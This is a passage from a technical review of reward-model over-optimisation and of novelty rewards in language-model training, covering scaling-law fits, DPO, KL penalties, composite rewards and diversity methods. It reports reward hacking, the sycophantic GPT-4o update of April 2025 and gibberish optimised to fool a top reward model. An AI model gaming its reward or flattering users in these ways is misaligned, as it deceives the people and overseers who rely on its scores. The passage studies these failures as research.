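One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100 responses, the proxy's highest score was 0.90, for a clearly less expected answer that described a tornado full of sharp debris. The gold model scored that answer −0.34.

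Results for single prompts are noisy, so the rise and fall is clear only in averages over many prompts. The winner among 30,000 responses to the riddle was a pothole, which received a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's. So the gold model's scores can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

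### Where the peak lies

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init),

where π_init is the policy before optimisation. They measured KL in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Best-of-n sampling has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses costs about 6 nats.

Two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from its starting value:

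best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score improves early on, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

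The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose that for some proxy α = 1 and β = 0.5 under reinforcement learning. The peak is at d = exp(1) ≈ 2.72, or a KL of 7.4 nats:

| Distance d | KL in nats | Gold score |
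|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping at 4 nats gives up only 4% of the best possible gain, but continuing to 55 nats loses all of it.

The position of the peak is much more sensitive. If β rises by a quarter, to 0.625, the peak moves to d = 1.82, a KL of 3.3 nats, and its height drops from 1.36 to 1.14. A developer who still trained to 7.4 nats would end up at a height of 1.02.

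A novelty term might well have this effect, because of what β seems to represent. Gao and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap between proxy and gold scores. The simplest is random error. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then the share of any gain in proxy score that is real is

variance of the gold score / (variance of the gold score + variance of the noise).

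When the gold score and the noise have equal variances, half the gain in the proxy score is real. The gold score still rises with the proxy score, only more slowly, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls.

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses that drift away from the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data. Optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think this drift accounts for most of β. A novelty term is meant to encourage drift, so if they are right, it should raise β and bring the peak closer, though they did not test this.

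With better reward models, the gold score peaked at a higher KL. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, whereas using 8,000 different ones gave clearly better results. The size of the policy had little effect on where the peak fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) takes another approach, combining several reward models.

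### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The usual defence against drift is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their experiments and varied it in one series of runs. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but the gold score at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

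*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers the explanation that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not distinguish between reward gained legitimately and reward gained by exploiting a flaw. If so, a developer cannot safely add a strong novelty term and rely on the penalty to filter out bad results.

However, over-optimisation does not depend only on distance from the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examined reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. In theory, k rounds of training with resets lead to the same optimal policy as one run with a penalty k times weaker, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), where β is now the penalty's coefficient. In the experiments,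 both procedures reached similar proxy rewards, but resets produced a significantly higher true reward.

How much KL a developer can safely spend also depends on the preference data. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution:

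gain in gold reward ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a typical prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation.

The useful budget grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many adds about 2.3 nats. If pM grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the largest possible gain rises by about 14%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy's responses, so the fit may be less close for full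 reinforcement learning.

If a novelty term draws the policy further from the reference model, it uses up some of the distance the policy can move before over-optimisation sets in, without improving quality. Collecting additional ordinary preference comparisons to make up for this would be expensive.

### Direct methods have the same problem

Several methods for encouraging novelty build on DPO, which can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with other functions. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with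 those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. When the constraint was loose, performance peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, and further training made the summaries worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

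Length was one of the features the models exploited. Correcting for it changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Blocking one known shortcut was evidently not enough, so patching a novelty measure each time a model finds a way round it may not work either.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that very different policies can minimise the DPO loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain only two comparisons, in which one annotator preferred the first response to the second and another preferred the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the policy treats those two responses alike. It can do so by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving both zero and putting all the probability on the third response, which no annotator judged.

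In a toy version of the problem, training a small network on a single comparison with DPO, IPO or SLiC moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and lowered the probability of those in it.

This bears on Diversified DPO and CrPO, which multiply the loss for each pair by a novelty weight. The weight changes how strongly training separates the two responses in a pair, but it doesn't limit where the remaining probability goes. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that these methods encourage only the kinds of originality found in the preferred examples, though that is their aim. Conflicting comparisons may also be common in creative writing, where tastes differ.

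### Rare responses with enormous scores

Relying on a KL penalty assumes that a policy cannot score very highly with bad responses without moving far from the reference model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this assumption is false for some kinds of error in the proxy reward. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error.

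What matters is how quickly extreme errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the product

exp(tx) · P(X > x)

grows without limit as x increases. In other words, the chance of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential. If it falls at least as fast as some exponential, the error is light-tailed.

For example, suppose that under the reference model the chance of an error above x is 1/x², which is heavy-tailed. A new policy behaves like the reference model 99% of the time and gives responses with errors above 1,000 the other 1% of the time. The average error rises by roughly 10 points or more, and the KL is only about 0.08 nats. Rarer but more extreme errors can produce the same rise with a smaller KL. If the policy instead gives responses with errors above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the average error rises by as much, and the KL is about 0.001 nats.

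With a light tail, where the chance of a score above x is exp(−x), the same two policies each have a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The KL penalty then works as intended, because an extreme score requires a correspondingly large divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true value V and error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty. This result is reassuring, but they note that error and true value do not seem to be independent in practice.

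They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, whose scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens that scored unusually high under the larger model. Outputting the best of these strings 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the penalty would easily outweigh the gain. They infer from the scores that the errors are probably light-tailed too.

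A novelty term can change the tail of the reward distribution, depending on its form. DARLING's diversity score cannot exceed 1, and a bounded reward rules out the failure. Surprisal under the reference model is unbounded but grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity, so its tail is light. The exponential of surprisal grows in proportion to rarity, so its tail could be heavy. CrPO's surprise score uses an exponential of this kind, though Ismayilzada and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A KL penalty would give much less protection if a developer used the raw score as a reward.

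### Several rewards at once

Adding a novelty term makes the reward a composite. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) believe their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, was the first to study over-optimisation in composite rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One, METEOR, measured how closely the reply's wording matched that of a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

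They first trained on each reward alone and tracked a separate evaluation score. In both cases the score rose and then fell, and they called the reward value at the peak the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards. The best combination differed from the proxy points they had found separately, because the two rewards were correlated. A developer therefore cannot tune a quality reward and a novelty reward separately and assume that both settings still hold when the two are combined.

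Fixed weights make over-optimisation harder to avoid because they set how much each reward counts, but not when to stop increasing it. One reward may pass its proxy point while increasing another still helps. The best weights for a short training run may also be wrong for a long one.

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed setting a target for each reward and learning the weights during training. Their most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point:

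maximise −KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every reward i,

where π₀ is the original model, vᵢ is the expected value of reward i and θᵢ is its target. Each reward has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that grows while the reward is below target and shrinks when it goes above. In this version the weight can become negative, so that training pushes an excessive reward back down.

This method achieved better evaluation scores than ordinary training with fixed weights, and it was more stable when training ran three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. For a novelty reward, the same approach would mean aiming for a chosen amount of novelty instead of as much as possible.

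The study's weakness is its evaluation score, an average of three measures of overlap with reference text and three that the researchers classed as measures of diversity. They say they chose this score because optimising either reward too far lowers it, not because it models human preferences. The experiment therefore cannot be used to estimate how often composite rewards fail. Finding the targets also requires some access to the true objective, which for novelty would mean asking people which responses they find original.

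Other ways of handling several objectives don't necessarily prevent over-optimisation. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* observes that when a method trains a range of policies, each with a different balance of rewards, each policy still maximises a single combined score. Each policy can therefore still exploit its score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which adding a reward seems to have damaged a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

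The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to the use of memory, and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI believes that together the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings may also have favoured agreeable answers directly.

Adding one reward can weaken the effect of another. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a developer adds a second reward that has the same spread as the first and is uncorrelated with it. The standard deviation of the total is √2 times as large, so the first reward now contributes about 29% less to each advantage. If the first reward discouraged some bad behaviour, it now does so less strongly, even if the new reward is harmless. OpenAI's account gives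 neither the algorithm nor the reward weights, so this is an illustration rather than a reconstruction of what happened.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and missed the problem before launch. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A novelty reward could also cause harm that goes undetected before release if the tests cover only appeal and variety.

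The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But it involved a deployed model and an added reward that the company had good reason to think would be useful.

### Accurate judges and high-scoring gibberish

Reward models have improved since 2022, but there is reason to doubt that a more accurate one would keep a novelty term in check. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, where developers most want novelty. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs held back for testing. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it and used them in an online form of DPO, which draws new pairs of stories from the policy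 as it changes.

Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the policies trained with verdict-only judges.

One reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge on 83% of the fixed pairs, up from 60% before its training. A policy trained against it reached a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players, and then fell to 501. At that point in training, a policy trained against the untrained judge was rated higher, at 542, even though that judge was less accurate on the fixed pairs.

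Raychev and colleagues measured quality with a learned judge rather than people, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive overall. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. But accuracy on human stories is not enough to show that a judge will remain reliable on the stories a policy learns to write, and a novelty term would probably make those stories less like human ones.

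A more extreme failure appears in Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their target was a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of accuracy. They optimised text against its score with no KL penalty, and evaluated the results on the prompts from NoveltyBench:

| Responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Reference answers from GPT-5 | +17.48 |
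| Optimised gibberish, first method | +33.64 |
| Optimised gibberish, second method | +43.78 |

All 800 responses from the second method scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, although any reader would recognise them as nonsense.

The low score for random tokens shows that the reward model rejects most nonsense, so strangeness alone doesn't earn a high score. The exploitable strings are rare, but optimisation finds them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched outside natural language to attack the reward model, so their results do not show that ordinary training would end up there. A KL penalty would strongly discourage such improbable text, whereas a surprisal bonus would add to the reward it already gets from the mistaken quality score.

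The findings are compatible with those of Kwa and colleagues, who tested other reward models. A very high score can exist but require so much KL divergence that training with a KL penalty never moves the policy towards it.

### How well the argument transfers to novelty

Writers on over-optimisation disagree about how far it can be avoided. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert calls it "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes harm as inevitable when a policy optimises an imperfect proxy aggressively and moves far from its starting point.

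*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that optimising an imperfect proxy need not make quality rise and then fall. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward scores every response wrongly but still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the best of more responses does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on whether optimisation favours the responses it misscores.

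Whether a novelty term takes the policy further from the reference model, as the argument about drift assumes, depends heavily on what the term rewards. Ordinary preference training also takes the policy a long way from the reference model, by concentrating it on a few answers. In the kitten example, "Smoky" had a probability of 1 in 4 under the reference model, so a policy that always gives that name has a KL of 2 bits. Suppose "Ash" also had a probability of 1 in 4. A policy that gives each name half the time has a KL of only 1 bit, so in this case a reward for diversity would bring the policy closer to the reference model. A policy that always answers "Isobar", as a surprisal reward might encourage, has a KL of 12 bits.

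There is therefore much stronger reason to expect extra over-optimisation from rewards based on surprisal than from rewards that spread probability over answers that are already likely under the reference model. Diversity rewards can still fail as proxies, as happened when Li, Zhang and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences in mathematics. The quality score was an exact check of the answer, so the novelty measure was the only proxy available to exploit.

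## The case for restoring variety without rewarding it

If models exploit novelty measures, developers could do without them. Some researchers argue that models lose variety because preference data favours familiar text and the usual KL penalty does too little to preserve less common answers. A novelty reward, they say, fixes neither problem and gives the policy another score to exploit. They recommend changing the data or the penalty instead, or prompting the finished model differently to get more varied answers.

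### The same story from four models

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five plain requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times per request. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as "keeper" and "clockmaker", and "lighthouse", which appeared in just over half.

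The models did not pick up this habit from published fiction. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno also searched OLMo 3's training data, which is public. The 11 words were rare in its web text, and only about 4% of the stories in its post-training data (3,053 of 78,958) contained any of them.

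The share of stories with these words was higher in the later stages of post-training: 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that preference data is responsible, but it isn't conclusive. Most of the stories with these words were in the SFT data. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the accepted response in each preference pair, so we can't tell from their figures whether annotators chose lighthouse stories over other kinds.

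They do not settle on a cause, but suggest that alignment may steer models towards the safest stories, since many of the others in the data involve copyrighted characters or adult content. Whatever the cause, some part of training must have amplified a small minority of examples, because simple imitation would have reproduced them at roughly their original rate.

### A preference for typical text

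*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such amplifier, typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read statements as more truthful.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses, each pair matched on prompt and correctness rating, and computed how probable each response was under two pretrained models. When one response was more probable by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. In four other preference datasets, the more probable response was preferred about 54% to 62% of the time.

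Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of the measured bias may be good judgement. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four additional datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters.

A small bias can have a large effect after training. Write the learned reward as the true reward plus a bonus for probable text, with weight τ:

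r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + τ log π_ref(y | x).

Putting this into the exact solution for KL-penalised training gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + τ/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β).

Suppose the reference model suggests "Smoky" for the grey kitten four times as often as "Misty", and the two names are equally good. Without the bias, the optimal policy keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. If τ equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 16 to 1. If τ is five times β, the ratio is 4,096 to 1. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it matters most in tasks such as fiction, where many answers are about equally good.

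Collecting more of the same preference data would not help, because a better-fitted reward model would learn the bias more accurately. But the formula also provides an argument for novelty rewards. The bias amounts to a penalty on surprisal, so a surprisal bonus with novelty weight λ = τ would cancel it exactly, and only a larger bonus would favour unusual text for its own sake.

Some evidence suggests that better data can restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. Outputs were more uniform or more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to it in either case. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid outputs. It also lists DivPO, which selects good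 but unusual responses for its training pairs, among data-based remedies. Repairing data and favouring novelty therefore overlap.

Removing typicality bias from the preference judgements themselves is harder. Zhang, Yu and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work and instead offer a workaround that needs no training.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling changes the prompt. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with a numerical probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full range of possible responses. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, and lowering that threshold increases diversity.

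This is because a model's most typical response depends on the kind of request. A model that always gives that response will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke. If asked for five jokes, it gives a typical list, which at least has five different entries. If asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives a typical distribution, which can resemble the one it learned in pretraining. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average probability it stated for each state closely matched how often that state appeared in a large pretraining dataset.

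On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling raised an embedding-based measure of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

| Task | One response per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

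For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

Another group had less success with the method in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), which compared it with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request achieved 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Asking for many answers at once clearly helps, but the evidence is mixed on whether also asking the model to state probabilities adds to the benefit.

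The method takes more time and computation because it generates five responses instead of one, and the more complicated request can lower quality, especially in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

### Changing the penalty

Other researchers keep the preference data and change the KL penalty. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) start from a case in which 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and 20% prefer the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is log 4. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 0.1, the optimal policy favours the majority's answer by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so it almost never gives the minority's answer.

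The penalty combines two quantities that Slocum and colleagues think a developer should control separately. One is the policy's entropy H(π), its average surprisal under its own probabilities, which is high when it spreads probability over many responses. The other is the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), the average surprisal of the policy's responses under the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

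E[r(x, y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

Setting α = β gives the ordinary objective. A higher α encourages variety without increasing the penalty for text to which the reference model assigns low probability. In the example, α = 1 would reproduce the raters' 80–20 split, but doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 still makes the majority's answer 1,024 times as likely as the minority's.

Slocum and colleagues do not recommend full proportional representation, because quality falls when α is high. A possible reason is that raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than taste. They disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the training dataset, and much of that disagreement may be noise, which a policy should not reproduce.

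The ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature applied to whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution for each token separately, so at high settings errors soon accumulate in a long response. Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution over complete responses and, in theory, keeps them in the same order of probability.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, pairing each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of diversity. It gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairings, and beat every sampling method they tried on six of them.

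Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, where the method it used most often usually worked. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. It beat DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. Models with more varied output did worse when they had only one attempt.

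*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the divergence used in the penalty. The usual choice, the reverse KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses, so it penalises the policy for dropping any of them. Suppose the reference model gives two names equally often and the policy gives one of them 99.9% of the time. The reverse KL is then about 1 bit and the forward KL about 4 bits. As the policy's probability of giving the second name falls to zero, the reverse KL hardly changes, while the forward KL grows without limit.

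Wang and colleagues derived versions of DPO for several divergences and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with each. Accuracy in their results is how often the trained model ranked the preferred response above the rejected one:

| Divergence | Accuracy | Distinct word pairs, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 0.206 |
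| Forward KL | 54.30% | 0.210 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two, and α-divergences form a family between reverse and forward KL. Forward KL raised the share of distinct word pairs by 39%, but its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Jensen–Shannon reduced accuracy only slightly but added little variety. Changing the divergence lets developers choose how to trade accuracy against variety, but it does not remove the conflict between them.

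### When the best solution is a single answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse is the concentration of a policy on one or a few modes, or peaks, of a probability distribution. They argue that even a perfect optimiser would often produce this, because the objective's best solution has only one peak. If so, better optimisation would not restore variety.

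One cause of lost variety is a weak penalty for departing from the reference model, which turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. The other is equal rewards, such as those for correct answers in mathematics. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratios, so no value of β, the penalty's weight, makes a rare correct method more common relative to the usual one.

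GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty has the same two problems, so the choice of divergence matters less than Wang and colleagues suggest. *Beyond Mode Collapse* still blames reverse KL and approximates forward KL instead, but it uses the divergence to train the policy toward a target distribution built from the rewards of sampled responses. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* similarly builds a target by removing incorrect answers from the model's distribution, then uses α-divergences to approach it. GX-Chen and colleagues criticize forward KL as a penalty for leaving the reference model, so their criticism does not apply to either method.

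Researchers also disagree about whether the KL penalty causes collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as counteracting it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every response possible under the reference model keeps some probability. But a policy that gives the minority's answer once in a million attempts meets that condition, and that is too rare for any user to notice. The penalty does oppose collapse, but at the usual settings it is too weak to have much effect.

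The remedy GX-Chen and colleagues recommend is to choose the desired distribution first and adjust the reward to produce it. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves the reward alone for responses below a quality threshold. Among the responses above it, MARA picks the one most probable under the reference model, z, and gives each good response y the reward

R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

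Less probable good responses get more reward, by exactly the amount that makes all good responses equally likely under the optimal policy. If "Smoky" has a probability of 1 in 4, "Isobar" has a probability of 1 in 4,096, both pass the threshold and β = 0.1, then "Isobar" gets about 0.69 more reward.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model had to produce either 1 or 2 at random. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the training runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. On open-ended prompts the gains were smaller. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 3.96 distinct answers after GRPO, 4.14 after MARA with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25. A reward model that was not used in MARA's training also scored MARA's answers higher than GRPO's. However, an embedding-based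 measure of diversity showed no improvement over GRPO.

Repairing the KL penalty is often equivalent to rewarding variety. MARA includes a novelty term, a surprisal bonus of weight β that applies only above a quality threshold. Soft Preference Learning with α above β is equivalent to keeping the ordinary KL penalty and adding an entropy bonus of weight α − β. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a forward KL penalty has the same optimum as a reverse KL penalty with a reshaped reward.

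These methods avoid using a separate measure of meaning or style, which a policy could learn to exploit. But they measure variety only by probability, so two spellings of one name count as two answers. MARA also still depends on a quality score to determine which unlikely responses receive the bonus.

### What prompting leaves behind

Advocates of novelty rewards reply that prompting and sampling can draw only on the variety a model still has. *Forty Shades of Blue* argues that the loss of diversity limits what a model can express after training. Its method therefore rewards diversity during training, but only for responses above a quality threshold.

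Tests of Verbalized Sampling partly support this reply. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at each stage of training a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at around 30%. About two-thirds of the base model's diversity was therefore still available after DPO. The prompt did not recover the rest, though some of that may have been poor writing not worth keeping.

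The case for changing the reward is stronger in mathematics, because the ordinary objective gives a rare but correct method no advantage over a common one. DARLING's reward gives the rare method an advantage, but Li, Zhang and colleagues compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO, so their results do not show how much a better prompt could have achieved.

Prompting also puts the work on the user. People who type "Write a story" will keep getting stories about lighthouse keepers unless the developer changes something. A developer could have the model write five stories for each request and show one at random, but would pay to generate four stories that nobody reads.

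## What the mathematics predicts as the novelty weight grows

Advocates of novelty rewards expect more variety with little loss of quality, while critics expect quality to fall as the novelty weight λ rises. The exact solution for KL-penalised training can show what a perfectly trained policy would do. The results for novelty terms below are derived from that solution, not from a published experiment, and the three example answers are invented.

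### Rewarding surprisal under the reference model

Write p(y) for the probability of response y under the reference model. For a single prompt, the policy π maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / p(y)],

with the probabilities summing to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Introduce a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

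r(y) − β (log [π(y) / p(y)] + 1) + μ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives the familiar result, p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), up to a constant.

Now add λ times the surprisal of the response under the frozen reference model. The reward becomes r(y) − λ log p(y), and the same steps give

π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 − λ/β) · exp(r(y)/β).

As λ rises from zero, the exponent on p falls from 1 and the reference model has less influence on the policy. At λ = β the exponent is zero, so the policy depends only on the reward. Above β the exponent is negative, so among equally rewarded texts the policy favours those that are less probable under the reference model.

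The tipping point is at λ = β because the KL penalty subtracts β from the objective for each nat of surprisal under the reference model, while the novelty bonus adds λ. Above that point, the objective rewards the policy for writing improbable text. If the reward model has a typicality bias of weight τ, the bonus must cancel that bias too, so the tipping point rises to β + τ.

Suppose β = 0.5 and a prompt has three possible answers. A common good answer has p = 0.90 and r = 1, an unusual good one has p = 0.099 and r = 1, and a piece of nonsense has p = 0.001 and r = 0.2. The optimal policy gives them these shares:

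| Novelty weight λ | Common good answer | Unusual good answer | Nonsense | Average reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
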